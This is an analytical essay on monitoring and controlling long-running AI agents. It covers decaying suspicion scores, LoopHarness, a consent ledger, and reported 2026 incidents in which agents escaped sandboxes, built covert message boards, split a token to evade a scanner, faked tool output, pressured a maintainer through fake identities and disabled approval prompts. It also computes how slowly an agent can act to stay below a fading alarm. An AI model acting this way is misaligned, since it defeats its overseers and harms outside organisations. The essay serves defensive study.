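Some agents pursue one goal in a loop, repeatedly looking for work, doing it and saving notes. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Does Not Compose* that the usual safeguards cover one round of this loop and clear their records before the next. The agent's notes carry over, including anything an attacker has planted in them.

If a safeguard fails in 5% of rounds and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 14 rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Wu and colleagues concede that failures are often not independent, because a fixed filter that blocks an attack once will block it every time. Their measurements show this, as the share of successful attacks against a safeguard that resets rose from 2.9% in five rounds to 6.2% in ten, but was still 6.2% in twenty.

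Another of their arguments doesn't assume independence, and resembles the limit on monitors of a single run. If an attack spread over several rounds gives the monitor exactly the same observations as honest work, the monitor will flag both equally often, no matter how long it stores those observations. To tell them apart, the gateway needs different evidence, such as a list of work it has already rejected or a way to detect tampering with the agent's notes.

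### When the score fades

Many monitors have nothing as definite as rows to count, so they estimate how suspicious each step looks and add the estimates to a running score. A designer may make the score fade over time so that a minor oddity doesn't count against the agent forever.

Suppose each step of a slow theft adds 0.05, the gateway multiplies the previous score by 0.9 at each step, and an alarm sounds at 0.6. Starting from zero, the score after step t is

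sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.05 = 0.5 (1 − 0.9ᵗ).

The score reaches 0.33 after 10 steps, 0.44 after 20 and 0.497 after 50. It never exceeds 0.5, because at that level the fading would remove as much as the next step adds, so the alarm never sounds, however long the theft continues. With this rate of fading, an agent can add up to 0.06 at every step without setting off the alarm.

If the score didn't fade, the alarm would sound at step 12, but it would also sound during honest work, which sometimes looks slightly suspicious. If an ordinary step adds 0.01 on average, a fading score settles around 0.1, well below the alarm level of 0.6. A score that never fades reaches 0.6 after about 60 steps, so any longer project would set off a false alarm, and raising the alarm level would only delay it.

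A total such as the number of rows sent avoids most of this difficulty. An honest agent that makes a thousand requests and sends 3,000 rows stays under a limit of 5,000, because the count goes up only when the agent sends rows. If a company can base its rule on something countable, it should prefer the count to a score.

Fading also helps an attacker who triggers one strong warning and then waits. Suppose a warning has size ρ, the gateway blocks a sensitive action while the score is at least θ, and the score is multiplied by γ each round. Wu and colleagues show that the gateway allows the action again after

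k = ⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ρ = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7, the score falls to 0.56 after one round and 0.39 after two, so the attacker has to wait only two rounds.

### A score that stops fading

Wu and colleagues' remedy, LoopHarness, surrounds the agent's existing safeguards with records that last for the whole loop. Its score after round i is

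Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢ Ξᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the strongest evidence of an attack in that round. The score normally fades because γᵢ is less than 1. Once the agent's work has broken one of a fixed set of rules, γᵢ becomes 1 and the score never falls again. Resubmitting rejected work counts as such a violation, as does tampering with the stored notes. An action's importance and the monitor's own uncertainty can lead to a review but don't raise the score, so that ordinary high-stakes work doesn't gradually make the agent look guilty.

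This score wouldn't catch the slow theft either. It keeps the maximum instead of a sum, so any number of steps worth 0.05 leave it at 0.05. To limit accumulation, LoopHarness uses a separate counter that stops the agent after B irreversible actions that break the written rules or come with evidence of an attack. If at most m irreversible actions can take place between two checks of the counter, the agent can take at most B + m − 1 actions that break the rules, however long it runs. With B = 5 and m = 2, the limit is six. LoopHarness needs another model to detect unauthorised actions that the written rules allow. If that model detects each round containing such an action with probability at least δ, the expected number of these actions is at most m/δ, but nobody has measured δ directly.

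One experiment isolated the effect of fading. On 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a public benchmark, the agent's work triggered a warning of 0.8, and the attacker tried the blocked action after a few quiet rounds. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Quiet rounds | Score cleared each round | Score fades | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
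| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.0% |

The fading score failed after two rounds, as the formula predicts. Across five types of attack, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against simpler set-ups. When there was no attack, the agent completed 96.9% of the tested tasks with LoopHarness and 97.4% without any defence. Each type of attack broke a rule that one part of LoopHarness was built to check, and the simpler set-ups lacked the necessary records. The results therefore show that the records work for known rules, but provide little evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated.

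If the score never fades, an attacker can stop the agent's work by triggering it. When an attack did only this, no run completed all its tasks, whereas the unprotected agent always did. LoopHarness has no procedure for an authorised person to clear the score, and Wu and colleagues say it needs one.

The LoopHarness tests produced no unnecessary stops in honest runs, but those runs lasted at most 20 rounds. If each honest round had a 0.1% chance of triggering the permanent score by mistake, it would be triggered in about 2% of 20-round runs and 39% of 500-round runs. The tests therefore don't show how LoopHarness would perform on long projects.

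### Putting the record in front of a reviewer

A gateway that isn't sure about an action can hold it and ask a person, who also needs the relevant history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send that file, the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and nothing in the request shows where the contents came from.

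The Cumulative Consent Ledger tracks the origin of every file. When the agent creates a file, the ledger records every source of the material that went into it. This may overstate what the file contains, because the agent may have copied little from some sources, but the ledger doesn't lose track of a sensitive one. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In the example, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer has to judge whether it is one.

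Hossain and colleagues compared this screen with three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
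| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Tool call, restriction and log of events in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last two screens, the log and the ledger, contained the same facts, so comparing them shows whether the ledger's arrangement helps. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 forbidden requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between the tasks, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The study therefore doesn't establish that the ledger leads to better decisions than a plain log, though the ledger may save reviewers a few seconds.

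The ledger did not help volunteers catch violations that depended on a connection across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 with either screen. This is disappointing, since such connections are the main reason to show a reviewer the history. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of several files, and that a diagram might work better.

The volunteers also had reason to be alert, because half of the requests were forbidden. An employee who sees one bad request in a thousand would probably pay less attention. Even under these favourable conditions, the best screen let through almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

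The monitor behind the screen did better in a separate test without human reviewers. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and reported incomplete evidence for the other six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless cases. Hossain and colleagues then used it as a gateway that blocked both violations and cases with incomplete evidence. With a small Llama model as the agent, forbidden effects fell from 43.3% of attacked runs to 5.0%, and the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. A small Qwen model gave similar results.

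Removing parts of the monitor showed how much each kind of record contributed. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor detected 69. It detected 48 without the links between files and their sources, and 16 without the accumulated record of earlier steps. The drop from 69 to 16 is too large to dismiss, though the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks because the violations were scripted variations on 16 basic attacks.

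### What no record fixes

A gateway can't record effects it doesn't observe. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some events from their monitor, it detected 51 of the 80 violations instead of 69. Blocking every case with incomplete evidence still prevented most forbidden effects, but the agent then completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. Some effects never appear in any computer record. Sandhu remarked that a consultant who wants to leak a client's secrets can use the telephone.

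A record also doesn't help much if an agent or a person has several. Sandhu's model requires everyone to have exactly one identity in the system, and only good administration can ensure that. Otherwise, someone with two accounts could read about a different oil company with each. Agents behind different gateways could do the same and combine their findings in a shared folder. The company running the gateways can prevent this with one central record for all of them, but then every decision depends on that record being available. Each gateway also has to check and update the record in a single operation, or two of them could approve the last 900 rows at the same moment.

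Even a complete record catches nothing unless the policy has a rule that uses it. The first policy that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote for Alice's email had no origin rule. When they replayed calls from their live trials, that policy allowed five emails whose text came from the wrong tool, although the gateway had recorded the origin each time. With the origin rule added, the policy refused all five. But the rule checks only the last tool, so an agent could pass an attacker's text through the extraction tool and send the result. Preventing that takes another rule about what goes into the extraction tool. Some rules, such as the one about why a colleague is busy, can't be checked from the record of a single run.

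Keeping a record also creates a privacy risk. To check whether two totals together reveal a customer's balance, the gateway has to store both totals and which customers they cover. To trace files, it has to store who opened each one. After a few years, the company has a detailed history of its customers and staff in one place, which is an attractive target for a thief.

The company can reduce the risk by storing less. For example, it can store a row count, which contains no customer data. It can also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, which lets the gateway recognise an exact copy without keeping the file. However, the fingerprint won't match if even one character of the file changes. The company can also delete old entries, but this has much the same weakness as a fading score. If it deletes them after 90 days, an agent can send one total in January and the other in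 May, and the gateway will have no record of the first to compare with the second.

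## Have AI agents taken these routes in practice?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments designed to test a defence. But in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute reported unplanned incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions on real systems. Some agents got through a barrier by exploiting a flaw in it, others used a route that no barrier covered, and the largest incident involved both.

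### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI was trying out internally. In one test, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in it and then posted its result to GitHub.

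This was a break, because the sandbox had a flaw that OpenAI could repair. The post was harder to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from an agent running on a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The second case was a miss and an example of splitting. While solving a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split and disguised the token so that the scanner never received it whole. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

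This model disguised data because a check was in its way, without any instruction planted by an attacker. KAIROS, the boundary monitor described earlier, assesses where data came from on the assumption that the agent doesn't disguise the data it handles. That assumption is less safe than it looked.

OpenAI noticed both cases through its monitoring of internal use, though it doesn't say when, and paused access to the model. It attributes them to the model's persistence, since earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this model to retain them.

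OpenAI then added a monitor that reviews the whole trace instead of single actions and can pause the session to ask the user to look. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed, or how often the monitor interrupted legitimate work, though it says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions. In one of the missed cases, the model needlessly started a second coding agent with its approval prompts turned off. This may have done no harm, but an agent could do the same thing to create an intermediary with fewer restrictions than its own.

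### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

A day later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve secret text called a flag. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

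Each agent worked in its own sandbox and should have had no contact with the others, but the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages. On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on that service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own, creating a covert channel that the isolation between the agents did not prevent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents built this first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them and exploited no vulnerability.

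On 26 May, the agents exploited a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. On 26 June, they used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service. Each exploit did more damage because an agent that found a way out could tell the others through the board.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Heavy use by the agents crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the stolen access, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. But the leaders of that response did not understand that the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board.

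These repairs fixed the breaks OpenAI knew about. They left the covert channel open, because agents could still read what other agents wrote in the rebuilt service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the following days. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, worked on it with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part.

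From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when the agents were attacking its internal network, and OpenAI linked this to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

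### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flags without exploiting anything, but they had read online that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents obtained their flags, so they could have submitted them days earlier, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

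OpenAI lists four causes: agents sought high scores by unintended means, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The last cause resembles the problem of intermediaries. One agent reasoned that its instructions didn't cover running code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. Neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's systems, so under the intersection rule for delegated tasks, the message would not have authorised the first agent to run code there.

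Some agents refused to take part and, in their reasoning, called the attack unethical. A few of them tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR also found that agents had tampered with their own records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool output. The fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. A gateway that relies on a record of earlier steps therefore has to collect that record somewhere the agent can't write to.

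METR's findings have limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on which questions to answer. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and could remove confidential details before publication. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident they would have caught any.

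OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had such monitors in July but didn't run them on these tests. The estimate is plausible, though OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. People also saw the warnings OpenAI did get and let the work continue, so they might have done the same after another alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on this failure to act, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

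### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs in which Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the access.

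Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the tests, had left the connection open. By Anthropic's account, the models therefore had no barrier to get past, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that they "broke out" of their environment. Testing for internet access before the first run could have revealed the open connection, but a security patch wouldn't have helped.

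In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting a fictional company's computers to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security removed it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent back that company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Here, the route was approved code running later on somebody else's machine. A gateway around Claude's sandbox could have refused the upload, but once the package was published, the gateway would have had no control over who installed it.

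The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

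Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to do what people intend. This explanation fits the false instructions and the open connection, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well because the model had already identified the system as real. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos 5's behaviour was less than ideal in how far it went to publish its package.

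### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 tests from late July that compared seven models as agents trying to break into two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous cyber requests.

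In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The agent was trying to use the maintainer as an intermediary. If the maintainer had agreed, the code would have run later on the computers of everyone who installed the software.

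Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs had found a place to leave each other messages.

The agents in this test had internet access by design, and no check covered what they did with it, so they did not need to escape their sandboxes. No sandbox failed, and AISI found no agent that tried to escape. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed that data was leaving one machine through an anonymity network, and it stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

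AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the necessary instructions. AISI also says it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to OpenAI's account of the same test, the prompt listed the networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. The agents therefore had a stated boundary but weren't explicitly banned from everything outside it.

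AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

The agent in July had tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people will install. AISI then tested how often models would carry out such an attack against simulated targets outside the scope of their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

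The test design made an attack more likely than it would be in ordinary work. AISI had turned off OpenAI's classifiers, and Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The figures count only completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

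In a further version, AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Clearer instructions are easy to add and worth having, but they were not a substitute for a barrier in this case.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose gateway holds actions for approval should therefore not let the agent interpret the answer. Under commit-time authorization, for example, the reply would not have counted as approval because it didn't name an exact action.

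OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion in its own safety overview, which describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of its evidence is a simulation of internal coding work. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by Socket, a company that sells software security, reports that the simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra enabled every available action, turned off approval for each one, and then scheduled an automation, which created a standing job without a gateway.

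The two results are compatible, because ordinary coding tasks usually have a permitted solution, whereas AISI's model started from a list of failures. Astra may well cause fewer problems than Sol in routine work but more when it is stuck, partly because it is more capable.

In an AISI test reported in December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had told the models to attack, so the test provides no evidence about disobedience, and nobody was defending the network. But the results suggest that a stuck agent is now more likely to find whatever flaws its sandbox has.

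AISI had tightened the security of its evaluations by then and ran this test with the internet off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error still gave the models more network access than AISI had intended. Anthropic's tests had a similar fault, and some of AISI's July runs had a faulty prompt. If specialists in dangerous AI make such mistakes, an ordinary company should expect to make them too.

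### How common is this?

Some of these accounts report how many runs or tasks there were, so they yield a rate.

| Test | Outcome counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review, Claude models | Run that reached a real organisation's systems | 6 of 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra | Serious flag | 34 in 54,218 tasks | 0.06% |
| AISI's live test, GPT-5.6 Sol | Run with unsanctioned action on the internet | 1 of 35 runs | 3% |
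| AISI's live test, Mythos 5 | Run with unsanctioned action on the internet | 9 of 43 runs | 21% |
| AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra | Completed supply-chain attack | Not stated in coverage | 29.2% |

The highest rate is almost 7,000 times the lowest, mostly because the tests counted different things under different conditions. The 21% for Mythos 5 overstates how many agents misbehaved independently, because some reused what an earlier agent had left behind. None of these figures estimates how often a records assistant would email customer data to an auditor.

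AISI has also measured a milder form of misbehaviour, cheating, which it defines as any out-of-scope or prohibited action an agent takes to achieve its goal. Every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Most of the cases come from tests in which the developer or AISI had told the agent to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards, so they are probably a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness can reduce an agent's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though it measured this itself, on a single test.

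But the behaviour began in tasks other than hacking tests. The long-running model was trying to train a language model efficiently. The first note on OpenAI's message board was about a missing protein database, and a few days earlier another agent had tried to misuse the same service because it couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet task. In each case, an agent had been given a goal it couldn't reach by permitted means, which can also happen in ordinary office work.

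There have been other incidents. For example, Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. These incidents don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many similar agents ran without causing trouble.

The count also leaves out every case that nobody noticed. There may be many, since an action the gateway misses leaves little in the logs. Anthropic's earliest incidents went undetected for about three months, and the company found them only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. Companies that keep full transcripts and search them will report more incidents than companies that don't, even if their agents behave better.

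Early reports can also be wrong about which events belong together. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also made limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI also clarified that the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from its own, and that Astra wasn't involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

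### Rogue agents or persistent ones?

People who have studied the same incidents disagree about what they mean. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". On this reading, the agents knowingly went beyond their authority, organised themselves and hid what they were doing, and more capable agents might do the same with worse results.

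Others see agents that tried too hard to finish an assigned task. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic saw no evidence in its six runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. AISI describes the deception in its test as a by-product of pursuing the task.

OpenAI partly agrees with both views. It calls the attack a warning shot and the behaviour misaligned, but it also describes the attack as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents.

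The evidence supports the view that this behavior starts with agents persisting at assigned tasks. Every agent described in detail began with a task somebody had given it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of an effort to pass a test. But persistence doesn't explain everything that followed. Some agents on the message board stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials for the group, and others risked failing their tasks to run experiments for it. Many stated in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

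For a company choosing defences, whether an agent will disguise its actions matters more than the agent's motive. The agents that split a token, edited old posts and faked tool output all disguised their actions, though each may have been trying only to finish its task.

The motive matters more for predicting what agents will do next. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that an independent investigation should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. METR's own investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. OpenAI has published a partial answer to the second. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems and passed messages without permission. OpenAI says the training reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more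 likely to use similar methods in July.
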